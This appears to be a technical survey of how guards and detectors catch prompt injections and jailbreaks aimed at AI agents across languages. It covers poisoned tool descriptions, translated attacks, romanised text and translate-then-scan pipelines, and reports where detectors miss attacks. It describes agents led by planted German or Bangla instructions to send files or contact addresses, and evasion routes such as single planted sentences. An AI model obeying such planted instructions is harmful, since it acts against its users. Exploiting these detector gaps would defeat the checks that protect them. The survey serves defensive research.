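Suppose the scanner misses a poisoned weather tool with a German description. A user asks for tomorrow's weather, and the agent prepares to send a file to an unknown address. The guard may stop the call without understanding any German, because sending a file has nothing to do with the weather. If the user had asked the agent to send that file, the same call would be harmless.

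The request is normally trustworthy because it comes from the user, but the history may contain planted instructions. Language could affect how well a guard processes either one. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested this only for the request.

### A test that changes only the request

The LinguaGuardBench benchmark consists of 1,220 labelled steps from AgentDojo's agent tasks, 868 of them safe and 352 unsafe. These steps come from only 58 different user requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, keeping file names, addresses, dates and amounts intact. The history, the proposed call and the label stayed identical, so a translation error could not have removed an attack.

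A person read all the German, French and Turkish translations. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so for those languages they relied on two language models and on translations back into English. They repaired four Amharic requests, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner", but other errors may remain.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger count 19 guards, including a control that never receives the request. Fourteen are general language models given the same English prompt. The other four, TS-Guard, ShieldAgent, Safiron and AgentDoG, are models trained to judge what agents do.

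Some guards change their verdicts even when nothing important has changed. To measure this, the team made a placebo version of each request that differed from the original only in its spaces. They then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed with the placebo:

$$\text{adjusted change}=\text{changed after translation}-\text{changed after placebo}$$

GLM 5.2, for example, changed 6.6% of its verdicts when the requests were in German, but it changed 6.1% with the placebo, so its adjusted change is 0.5 points. Nemotron Nano 9B changed 2.5% in German and 1.2% with the placebo, so its adjusted change is 1.3 points. Without the adjustment, GLM 5.2 would look much more sensitive to German than Nemotron.

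### Changed verdicts in small guards

The table shows the average adjusted change, in percentage points, for guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters. It leaves out the smallest general model, which blocked so few steps that its results mean little.

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four purpose-built guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
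| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The averages rise as the languages get rarer, but three guards, ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, account for about 60% of the total change in Amharic. Without them, the average rises only from 1.1 points in French to 2.6 in Amharic. Amharic is the only one of the five languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet, so its script may cause some of the effect.

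Rewording the requests in English usually changed fewer verdicts than translating them. The team tried six kinds of rewording, including typing errors, a terse style and a human paraphrase. ShieldAgent's adjusted change averaged 3.5 points for rewordings and 7.7 for translations. AgentDoG's averages were 1.8 and 4.3, and no other guard's average for rewordings exceeded 1.4.

However, an average over six rewordings can hide a large effect from one of them. Polite, wordy English lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false-positive rate by 4.8 points and raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3.0. For each guard, this was a bigger change than any of the five translations caused. A team that tests a guard in several languages should therefore vary the style of its English requests too.

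### More missed attacks or more false alarms

A changed verdict can correct a mistake or cause one. The table shows each guard's recall on unsafe steps and false-positive rate on harmless steps when requests were in English, and how many percentage points each changed when the requests were in Amharic.

| Guard | English recall | Change in Amharic | English false-positive rate | Change in Amharic |
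|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | +1.7 | 33.8% | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0.0 | 30.3% | +2.8 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | +0.3 | 7.1% | +1.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | -7.4 | 17.2% | -1.4 |
| Safiron 8B | 41.2% | -3.1 | 18.3% | -0.6 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 91.8% | +1.7 | 43.8% | -3.8 |

(Safiron and ShieldAgent judge the whole history up to the proposed call, while the labels apply to single steps, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other guards.)

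Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B lost between 3.1 and 7.4 points of recall in all five languages. In Amharic, it missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps than in English. Its false-positive rate also fell. If its scores were normally distributed, as in the invented detector example, lowering the threshold to restore the English false-positive rate would raise recall in Amharic only from 46.6% to about 49%.

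Several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters instead blocked more harmless steps. The largest increase was 5.0 points, for Nemotron 3.5 30B in Amharic, which means it blocked about 43 more of the 868 harmless steps. This guard's false-positive rate didn't consistently rise with the rarity of the language, though, since it rose by 4.7 points in German and fell by 0.8 points in Swahili.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the link between size and type of error as a tendency, and it may be weaker than it appears. Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B caught every unsafe step in every language they were given, but they also blocked at least 30% of harmless steps in English. The general models' answers produce a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system blocks a call at 0.5 or above. Translating a request could therefore lower an attack's score from 1 to 0.5 without affecting recall. When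 Demirkiran and Ernstberger blocked calls only at a score of 1, Nemotron 3.5 30B's average adjusted change rose from 2.2 to 5.7 points. Recall at this stricter threshold would show whether larger guards also lose some ability to recognise attacks.

The effect of a guard's size is also hard to separate from the effect of its quality, because the general models that lost recall were among the weakest guards even in English. A team may therefore learn more from a guard's English error rates than from its parameter count.

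The choice of guard matters much more than language. Suppose 20% of attacks would succeed without a guard, as in the earlier example of a language the agent reads well. With Nemotron Nano 9B as the guard, 9.2% would succeed at its recall for English requests (54%), and 10.7% at its recall for Amharic requests. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 0.5% would succeed. These figures assume that each guard does as well on calls caused by poisoned descriptions as on the AgentDojo steps, which may not be true.

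### A few requests cause many of the changes

TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish, or about 113. About 21 of these came from a single request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, where it went from blocking 12% of the steps to blocking 92%. Long requests with numbered lists of tasks caused similar jumps, up or down, in several guards. In Swahili, Nemotron 3.5 30B went from blocking 95% of the steps for one request to blocking 37%.

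Demirkiran and Ernstberger found a significant change in recall or the false-positive rate in 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. With two rates for each combination, about eight significant results could occur by chance. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treated the 589 agent runs as independent although the runs share only 58 requests. Some of the 39 changes might disappear with a different set of requests, but half of all combinations is too many to dismiss as chance.

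Testing a guard on long translated requests is an easy first check. A team needs to translate only the request and can leave the history and proposed calls unchanged, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did. A few such requests may be enough to reveal a problem.

### Do the best guards use the request at all?

Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change any verdicts in any of the five languages, because its verdicts did not depend on the user's request. The team ran the same model and prompt with and without the request, three times each on every step, and all 3,660 pairs of verdicts agreed.

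So Gemini's perfect consistency does not show that it understands requests in Amharic. It could judge these steps from the history and the proposed call alone, probably because planted instructions are visible in the history and the agent often repeats what the user wants. A guard that doesn't use the request isn't affected by its language, but it may flag a suspicious-looking transfer that the user asked for, or miss an ordinary-looking one that the user didn't ask for.

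The evidence for other frontier models is limited. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in German, French or Turkish, and GLM 5.2 showed only a 1.1-point drop in false positives in French. The team tested neither in Swahili or Amharic, so the only frontier guard they tested in low-resource languages was one that ignored the translated text.

For guards that do use the request, Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that some of the changes come from a language mismatch. An agent often restates its task in English before it acts. If the request is in Turkish, the guard then sees the task in two languages and may treat the two versions as inconsistent. In line with this, TS-Guard's adjusted change was 4.1 points on steps where the history repeated most of the request's important words and 2.4 points on the others.

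Several guards showed the reverse. AgentDoG's adjusted change was 2.4 points when the history repeated the request and 7.2 points when it did not. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest this is because such guards treat a foreign-language request as suspicious when nothing else explains the task.

Both explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing the results. They had predicted that changes would be concentrated in steps where the history did not repeat the request. Because the two explanations imply opposite patterns, almost any result would fit one of them. TS-Guard also changed more verdicts on the repeated-request steps when the request was reworded in English, so a difference in language can't be the whole reason. A better test would be to translate the agent's restatements too. If the language mismatch is the cause, most of TS-Guard's extra changes should then disappear.

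For tool poisoning, the more important experiment would be to keep the request in English and translate the planted instruction. German or Chinese text in a tool description can be very effective against agents, but LinguaGuardBench does not test whether a guard would recognise the resulting calls. It also does not test any remedy, so translating requests before the guard reads them is only a suggestion.

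### Agents that obey more attacks outside English

Two other studies help show how agents' compliance varies with language. They measured the agents' own behavior and did not test a detector or guard.

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated 805 agent tasks into 11 languages but left the tools and documents in English. Native speakers checked about a quarter of the translations and judged 94% of those good enough to answer. Four hundred of the tasks came from Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents that use tools. The table shows the attack success rate for agents based on two models.

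| Language | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7% | 48.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| German | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Portuguese | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 58.7% | 44.7% |
| Average of all 11 | 47.3% | About 57% |

Attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded more often in every other language than in English. The amount of available data does not explain how the languages rank, since Chinese was the worst and Hebrew, at 40.5%, was among the better ones. The ranking also depends on the model. Qwen2, from a Chinese company, was safer in Chinese than in English.

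The agents did worse on ordinary tasks outside English, but this did not protect them from attacks. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy on a set of general assistant tasks was about 10 points lower than in English, and attacks succeeded 14.6 points more often. Attacks may still fail in languages that a model barely understands, but these results don't test that because none of the 11 languages is low-resource.

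It is unclear whether the attacks behind these rates were translated. Hofman and colleagues write in one place that they preserved the adversarial prompts exactly, and in another that direct translations of English jailbreak prompts were enough to make agents break their rules. If the attacks stayed in English, the results concern the language of the task around them. If they were translated, the results are closer to the case of a planted instruction in another language.

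*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tests agents on harmful requests from users, not on prompt injections. Each of the 296 requests included a web address, and the agent had to decide whether to fetch the page. The paper calls a decision to fetch it "tool admission". Across ten models, the average admission rate was 46.9% in English and 67.4% in six other languages.

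Outside English, the models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not simply more willing to use tools. The team also tested four commercial models on harmless requests to summarise the same pages. These models fetched the page for about 95% of the harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but they admitted 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo.

A model can act on a request it doesn't understand. Four small models fetched the page for 92% of the Igbo requests, but when asked to summarise those requests in English, they identified the goal of only 10%. Their final answers were often useless rather than harmful. A test that counts only harmful answers could therefore rate a confused model as safe, even though an attacker who only needs the agent to contact an address might already have succeeded.

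The effect was even larger in romanised text. When Nawal and colleagues converted the Hindi requests into Latin letters, average admission by the four commercial models rose from 43.4% to 69.7%. For Chinese, it rose from 43.9% to 74.4%. The increase varied widely between models. In Chinese, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23.6% to 81.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 43.9% to 50.7%. These results are another reason not to assume that agents will ignore romanised instructions, even though romanised attacks were less successful in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's tests. However, software produced the Latin spellings and all four models date from 2025, so people's own spellings or newer models could give different results.

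Translating the text into English first reduced the extra risk in some cases but did not remove it. In MAPS, translation lowered GPT-5-mini's average attack success rate outside English from 47.3% to 40.4%, still well above the English rate of 32.7%. In the admission study, the rate at which the commercial models admitted harmful requests fell from 73.3% to 50.0% for Igbo but rose slightly for Chinese, from 44.0% to 45.6%.

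Nawal and colleagues also translated the system prompt and the harmless tool description into the language of the request. The share of harmful requests admitted rose by a further 5.8 points in Chinese, 11.2 in Hindi and Swahili, and 12.1 in Igbo. They changed both texts together, so the tool description may account for only part of the increase. A team that translates its tool descriptions should still retest the agent, even if a scanner finds nothing wrong with the translations.

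## Does multilingual training close the gap?

Multilingual training can restore most of the recall that a detector loses outside English, but it may leave false positives far too high. In one experiment, translated training examples raised recall on jailbreaks from 47% to 97% in a test mostly of low-resource languages. A harm classifier trained on 46 languages missed few harmful prompts in its multilingual test, but in two language groups it flagged about two-thirds of the harmless prompts.

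Developers can translate labelled examples into every language they need, train on a few languages and rely on transfer to the rest, or build a classifier on representations that many languages share. Much of the evidence again concerns jailbreaks and harmful content, but some tests cover prompt injections in Bangla, Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

### Translating both harmful and harmless texts

*HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026) describes a harm classifier from Astroware AI, with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. In early tests, the developers found that a classifier trained only on English missed many more harmful prompts after they were translated, though they give no figure. When they then added translations of only the harmful prompts to the training data, the resulting classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

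A little probability explains why. If $x$ is the content of a text and $L$ its language, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x,L)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x,L)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful},L)}{P(x\mid \text{harmless},L)}+\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid L)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid L)}$$

The last term depends only on how many harmful and harmless texts the training data contains in that language. Suppose it contains 950 harmful Chinese texts and 50 harmless ones. If the content of a new Chinese text gives no clue, a classifier that has learned these proportions will assign it a 95% probability of being harmful. If the training data contained no harmless Chinese texts, the classifier would label any Chinese text harmful based on its language alone.

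To fix this, the developers included both harmful and harmless prompts in every language. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic with similar vocabulary, such as a question about fire investigation for a prompt about arson, and translated both. The final training set had about 1.2 million prompts, 37.3% of them English. The table shows results for the smaller version.

| Language group | Harmful share of training texts | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
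|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The developers compare these false-positive rates with an average of 4.3% on seven English benchmarks, which makes every other group look much worse than English. The 22.1% in the table is a fairer baseline because it appears to come from the same test. Against that baseline, three of the five groups have no real gap in false positives, but the gap is large for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, where the larger version still flagged 60.7% and 52.6% of harmless prompts.

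The developers' figures don't support their explanation that the two groups had a shortage of harmful training texts. Both groups had a larger share of harmful texts than Chinese, Japanese and Korean did. Most of the Indic training texts were harmless, so the last term in the formula should have made the classifier more lenient. Balancing the classes removes one cause of false positives, but there must be another, perhaps poor translations.

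The group names may also suggest broader coverage than the test had. The reported averages fit a test with ten European languages, three East Asian languages and one language in each of the other groups. PolyGuardPrompts has exactly this mix and is the test set for PolyGuard, a family of open harm classifiers trained on about 1.9 million examples in 17 languages. The Indic row is therefore probably just Hindi, and the Southeast Asian row just Thai. The results have no row for African languages, although the training data covered seven.

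On PolyGuardPrompts, the two versions of HaloGuard had average F1 scores of 86.1% and 88.0%, compared with 87.1% for the best PolyGuard model. These averages don't show how many harmless Hindi prompts a classifier blocks.

Producing the translations is hard. A language model asked to translate a harmful prompt may refuse in the target language, and the refusal can end up in the training data. In *HALOGUARD 1.0*, a filter that looked for English refusal phrases let a Swahili refusal through with a harmless label. One translation model produced repetitive loops in Yoruba. An automatic check for whether translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so some of the languages with the least data also had the weakest quality control.

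### How much recall translated examples restore

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared English-only and multilingual training more directly in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*. They started with 300 jailbreaks and 300 harmless prompts in English and kept 90% for training. They translated the other 60 into ten languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili, with Google Translate and checked the results by hand. With the English originals, the test set contained 330 jailbreaks and 330 harmless prompts.

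For the training data, a language model produced three translations of each prompt in each language and translated them back into English. Jiang and colleagues discarded translations whose meaning had changed, as well as translated jailbreaks that no longer worked. They then trained DeBERTa on the result with an extra loss term that draws texts with the same label together, whatever their language. For text $i$, it is

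$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the set of other texts in the training batch with the same label, $s$ is the similarity between two texts' representations, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar texts. The loss falls when the representation of a Tamil jailbreak moves closer to that of a Swahili jailbreak and further from that of a harmless Tamil prompt.

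The false-positive rates below are calculated from precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 52.7% | About 3% |
| DeBERTa, ordinary training, English only | 47.3% | About 2% |
| DeBERTa, ordinary training, multilingual | 97.0% | About 3% |
| DeBERTa, extra loss term, English only | 10.6% | Under 1% |
| DeBERTa, extra loss term, multilingual | 97.3% | Under 1% |
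| GPT-5, prompted | 99.7% | About 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 100% | About 17% |

The 10.6% in the fourth row is 35 jailbreaks. If the detector caught all 30 English ones, it caught only five of the 300 in other languages. But that result exaggerates the weakness of English-only training, because ordinary training on English prompts reached 47.3%. The extra loss term evidently made transfer worse when all the training examples were English. With ordinary training, translated examples raised detection from 47.3% to 97.0%, which is a fairer estimate of their benefit.

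DeBERTa, an English encoder, did surprisingly well in Tamil and Burmese. Labelled examples may make up for a poor encoder, but the test may also contain clues, such as length or formatting, that require little understanding of the language. Replacing DeBERTa with the multilingual mDeBERTa raised recall to 100%.

The comparison with Llama Prompt Guard 2 favours the new detector because Jiang and colleagues trained it on prompts from the same collection as the test. Their test texts also averaged 1,526 tokens, about three times what Prompt Guard 2 can process at once. If they did not split the texts, Prompt Guard 2 may not have processed some of the attacks.

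The headline F1 of 98.5% is the best of five runs, which averaged 97.3%. Training on translations without quality filtering gave 96.7%, within the range of the five runs, so it is unclear how much the filtering helped. Translated examples raised the recall of Qwen3-14B from 36% to 94%, but that of the older Qwen2.5-14B stayed at 35%.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, caught nearly every jailbreak without special training, but flagged more harmless prompts. GPT-5 took about 14 seconds per text, while the new detector handled 38 texts a second. A 14-second delay would be unacceptable in a chatbot but might not matter for a metadata scanner, which only has to process new or changed descriptions.

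*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) has the largest two-language comparison for prompt injections. It tested 15 guards on English and Russian versions of 4,417 attacks. Ten had higher recall in Russian. The table shows five of the 15.

| Guard | English recall | Russian recall |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 88% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 73% | 89.4% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol 0.5B | 79% | 86.1% |
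| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66% | 52.9% |

Oblakov and colleagues built the first of these guards and trained it on both languages, with more weight on Russian. At least 27.1% of the Russian test attacks overlap with the guard's training data. The guard missed only four attacks, so its recall would still be about 99.9% without the overlapping ones, but the remaining attacks could still resemble the training data in style. The guard also flagged 26.8% of harmless texts across all their benchmarks.

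All the texts in this comparison are attacks, so it can't show whether the ten guards recognise Russian injections better or just flag more Russian text. The results do show that recall isn't always lower outside English. But Russian has plenty of data, so we can't assume the same for Amharic.

### Planted instructions in English and Bangla

*MIPIAD* is the closest of these studies to tool poisoning, because it inserts attacks into documents that a model is supposed to read. The researchers placed instructions at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, question-answering passages, abstracts and code. They then translated the attacks and documents into Bangla with a translation model. The training and test sets contained different categories of attack, and both language versions of each document were kept in the same set.

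Their best detector combines two scores. One comes from Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the English and Bangla data. The other comes from TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses particular sequences of one to three characters and gives more weight to rarer ones. If $p_t$ and $p_l$ are the two probabilities, the combined score is

$$p=\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)p_l$$

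The researchers chose $\alpha$ on separate validation data. The table gives results for both languages together, with false-positive rates calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | AUROC | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 97.9% | 53% | 0.8939 | 0.9074 | 0.9322 |
| Qwen2.5 and TF-IDF combined | 89.2% | 11% | 0.9205 | 0.9346 | 0.9479 |
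| TF-IDF with a support vector classifier | 64.9% | 10% | 0.7686 | 0.8416 | 0.9819 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 98.6% | 93% | 0.8359 | 0.7999 | 0.9992 |
| English-only DeBERTa | 100% | 100% | 0.8333 | 0.5225 | 0.9981 |

Calculating the false-positive rates requires the ratio of attacks to harmless texts in the test. The stated ratio is about 10, but the last row is inconsistent with it. DeBERTa flagged every text, so its precision equals the share of attacks in the test. That precision was 0.7143, which implies 2.5 attacks per harmless text. A ratio of 10 would have given 0.91. The lower ratio also reproduces the accuracies reported for the other detectors, so it is almost certainly correct.

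The parity score is meant to show whether a detector works equally well in both languages:

$$\text{parity}=1-\left|F1_{\text{English}}-F1_{\text{Bangla}}\right|$$

A parity score of 1 means that the two F1 scores are the same. XLM-RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa have the best parity in the table, but only because they perform equally badly in both languages. One flags 93% of harmless texts and the other flags all of them. The combined detector has a larger gap of about 5 points but is far more useful. The researchers warn that parity can mislead in this way. Their formula also ignores the sign of the difference, so the score can't show in which language a detector did worse.

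DeBERTa flagged every English text too, so its failure is not evidence that English training fails on Bangla. The comparison doesn't include a Qwen2.5 detector trained only on English, so it can't show how much the Bangla examples helped.

TF-IDF's results suggest that the test may overstate how well detectors would catch real attacks. TF-IDF does not model meaning, yet it caught 64.9% of attacks from categories absent from its training data, with a false-positive rate of about 10%. The researchers suspect that their templates leave recognisable traces. An attacker who wrote an instruction from scratch in Bangla might leave no such traces.

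They also tested whether the combined detector protected seven language models. When the detector flagged a document, the system added a warning to the model's instructions instead of blocking the document. On average, the attack success rate fell by 9.9 percentage points in English, from 31.1% to 21.2%, and by 5.8 points in Bangla, from 26.0% to 20.2%.

The defence appears to work much better in English mostly because of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, for which attack success fell by 30.4 points in English and 12.3 in Bangla. Without that model, the average reductions are 6.4 points in English and 4.8 in Bangla. But as Qwen3.5-9B became more resistant, the share of attacked tasks in which it both ignored the attack and completed the user's task fell from 19% to 2%.

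### From a few languages to many

Translating training data into hundreds of languages is expensive, and many of those languages have no reliable translator. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to choose a few languages that would help with many others. They translated MultiJail's harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. They then averaged the representations for each language and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters.

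They picked one or two languages with more data from each cluster, 13 in total, and trained a harm classifier on translations of about 30,000 English examples. They expected training on Hindi, for example, to also help with languages that the encoder represents similarly. They held back 11 languages for testing, including Hausa, Sinhala, Pashto and Georgian.

Bansal and Mishra report that their classifier beats others of similar size and competes with larger ones. They describe it as supporting 100 languages, the number XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained on, but their main tests covered 24. They also count Swahili among the 13 high-resource languages, although Joshi and colleagues put it in class 2. The method may therefore still need labelled examples in some languages with little data.

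The use of F1 for the unsafe class makes the results harder to judge. Two of the six benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, are collections of harmful requests. On a test with no harmless texts, a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect F1, so a high score in Hausa could mean that the classifier flags Hausa text whether or not it is harmful.

Jiang and colleagues did include harmless prompts in their test. They left one language at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on it. Recall was between 93% and 100% in nine languages and 83% in Burmese. When they left out six languages at once, recall stayed above 94%. Most of the unseen languages had a relative in the training data. Tamil and Malayalam are closely related, as are Marathi and Gujarati. Burmese had no close relative in the data, which may be why its recall was lowest.

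These results are promising, but each language had only 30 harmless prompts. In most languages the detector flagged none of them, yet its true false-positive rate could still be about 10%, so the test can't confirm that it meets a 1% target.

### Classifiers built on shared representations

A large language model may already represent a sentence and its translation in much the same way. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 70B where this is most true. They gave it $N$ English sentences $e$ and their translations $l$, and calculated a score for each layer:

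$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(e_i,l_i)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i,l_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its translation, and the second is the average similarity between unrelated sentences. Without the second term, a layer that represents all sentences alike would look perfect. The score was highest at layer 57 of 81.

Verma and colleagues then trained a small neural network on that layer's output to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using translations of 2,800 English examples. Like the probes described earlier, the network needs a model's hidden states. Getting them takes almost no extra computation when the protected model is open, because that model calculates them anyway.

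The OmniGuard classifier averaged 86.4% accuracy on six multilingual benchmarks, compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard. It also did better than retrained versions of PolyGuard and another classifier in languages missing from its training data.

The 3-point lead on the six benchmarks is less impressive than it looks. Another classifier in the comparison, which flagged almost nothing, scored below 1% on four of the benchmarks, 39% on Thai tweets and 50% on Ukrainian texts. The four benchmarks where it scored below 1% must consist almost entirely of harmful texts, so accuracy on them is little more than recall. On the Ukrainian set, where false alarms also lower the score, PolyGuard scored 76.1% and OmniGuard 73.1%. The averages imply that PolyGuard was also slightly ahead in Thai.

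Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, did no training. They collected a "codebook" of 13,811 English attacks and used a ready-made multilingual encoder to represent each one. A new text in any language counts as an attack if it is similar enough to at least one entry. They tested this on English prompts translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1% for their main encoder, BGE-M3, on prompts translated with Google Translate.

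| Test data | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| Injections from another source | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (harmful content) | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

Within each row, translation lowered recall by at most about 10 points, while in English alone, recall differed by up to 89 points between datasets. Shared representations transferred across languages, but comparing texts with known attacks worked well only when the new attacks resembled the old ones.

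Recall outside English also depends on the encoder. On the first dataset, a different encoder had recall similar to BGE-M3's in English (24.4%), but on Chinese text from a second translation system it had only 4.8%, compared with 21.6% for BGE-M3. A model described as multilingual may not represent every language equally well.

The codebook also has a threshold problem. In a separate test on the first dataset, the full codebook caught 98.1% of English attacks but flagged 80.1% of harmless English texts. In Arabic, it caught 83.5% of attacks and flagged 45.8% of harmless texts. If both languages used the same threshold, a separate threshold for Arabic could recover some of the lost recall.

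These false-positive rates cast doubt on Alanova and colleagues' report that the filter prevented an average of 96.2% of otherwise successful attacks on the first dataset. A filter that catches only 20% to 26% of attacks could hardly do this, so they probably used a much looser threshold, which would also block many harmless texts.

### Test data and tool metadata

Translation leaves traces in a text, such as unusual word order or overly formal phrasing, and a detector can learn to rely on them. The risk is greatest when the training and test data come from the same English collection and the same translator, as with SEALGuard. HaloGuard's test was more independent, because both the original prompts and the translation process differed from those used in training. A test drawn from its own training data might not have revealed its high false-positive rates in Hindi and Thai.

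A better test would use attacks and harmless texts that native speakers wrote from scratch. Where that is too expensive, a team could at least use a different translator for the test data than for the training data. If recall falls sharply when only the translator changes, the detector has probably learned patterns specific to the first translator.

None of these seven papers reports a test on tool metadata. *HALOGUARD 1.0* explicitly excludes tool output and retrieved documents from its classifier's intended scope. The documents in *MIPIAD* are closer to tool metadata, but an instruction stands out more in an email than in a tool description.

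This difference affects what a developer should translate. Suppose a training set contains poisoned tool descriptions in Bangla, but its only harmless Bangla texts are news articles. The detector could learn that any Bangla text containing instructions for a model is an attack, a subtler form of the mistake HaloGuard made with Chinese. It would then flag ordinary Bangla tool descriptions. The harmless examples therefore need to include real tool descriptions in the same language, including some with instructions on when to use a tool or recommendations for another one.

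Detectors that use shared representations may also miss a single sentence planted in a long, ordinary description. OmniGuard averages over all the tokens in a text, and the codebook compares whole texts, so the altered description may look much like the harmless original. Scanning each sentence separately could help, but each extra scan could also raise a false alarm.

Fully translated training data also lacks the mixed-language text that makes up much of what a metadata scanner will read. Each translated text in HaloGuard's training set is in a single language, and its developers acknowledge that this covers mixed-language prompts only partly. Tool names and parameters usually stay in English, so a training set for metadata should keep them in English in both poisoned and harmless descriptions.

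## Does translating text before scanning close the gap?

Translation can probably restore much of the recall that an English detector loses in other languages, as long as the translator handles the language well and doesn't follow instructions in the text. The evidence for this is thin. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that first translates every prompt into English. It caught 94.3% to 99.5% of attacks in five widely spoken languages, but the paper does not compare it with the same detector without translation. A team can also avoid the problem by holding tool descriptions in unexpected languages for review, or by generating new descriptions from a tool's code.

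### The four steps and what can go wrong

Translate-then-scan means translating a text into English and running an English detector on the translation. A team can keep its existing detector and doesn't need translated training data. For example, if a server offers a weather tool with a Hindi description, the system identifies the language, translates the description, scans the English version, and accepts or rejects the original.

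Language identification often fails on mixed and romanised text, so the system may not translate an English description that contains one Hindi sentence. Sending every description through the translator avoids this, but it costs more and may alter text that was already in English.

Short technical descriptions are hard to translate because they give little context. German labels and instructions both often use the infinitive, so "Datei lesen" can name what a tool does or tell someone to read a file. If the translator picks the wrong reading, it can remove an instruction or create one. In mixed text, it may also translate a parameter name as an ordinary word, or leave a romanised Hindi word unchanged because it looks like a name.

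A translator sometimes leaves text untranslated. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. In the set of short single questions, 3.6% of the translations were still in English, compared with about 0.5% in the other six sets. If the same happened when translating Hindi into English, the detector would receive the original Hindi.

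The scan can also go wrong. Translated English may differ from the English in the detector's training data, so a threshold chosen on ordinary English may not suit translations. Length limits also still apply. Sentra-Guard cuts off every translated prompt at 64 tokens, so it would scan less than a third of a description that takes 200 tokens in English.

Finally, the detector scans the translation while the agent reads the original, so anything the translator left out reaches the agent unscanned. Giving the agent the translation would solve this, but the tool and parameter names would have to stay unchanged, since mismatched names caused failures in the joint test by government institutes.

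### How much recall translation could restore

A simple formula combines these errors. Let $p$ be the chance that the system routes an attack to the translator and the translator renders it faithfully, $r_E$ the detector's recall on English, and $r_0$ its recall on everything else. Overall recall is then

$$r=p\,r_E+(1-p)\,r_0$$

Suppose the system routes 95% of attacks correctly and translates 80% of those faithfully, so $p$ is 0.76. If $r_E$ is 0.95 and $r_0$ is 0.3, recall is

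$$0.76\times0.95+0.24\times0.3\approx0.79$$

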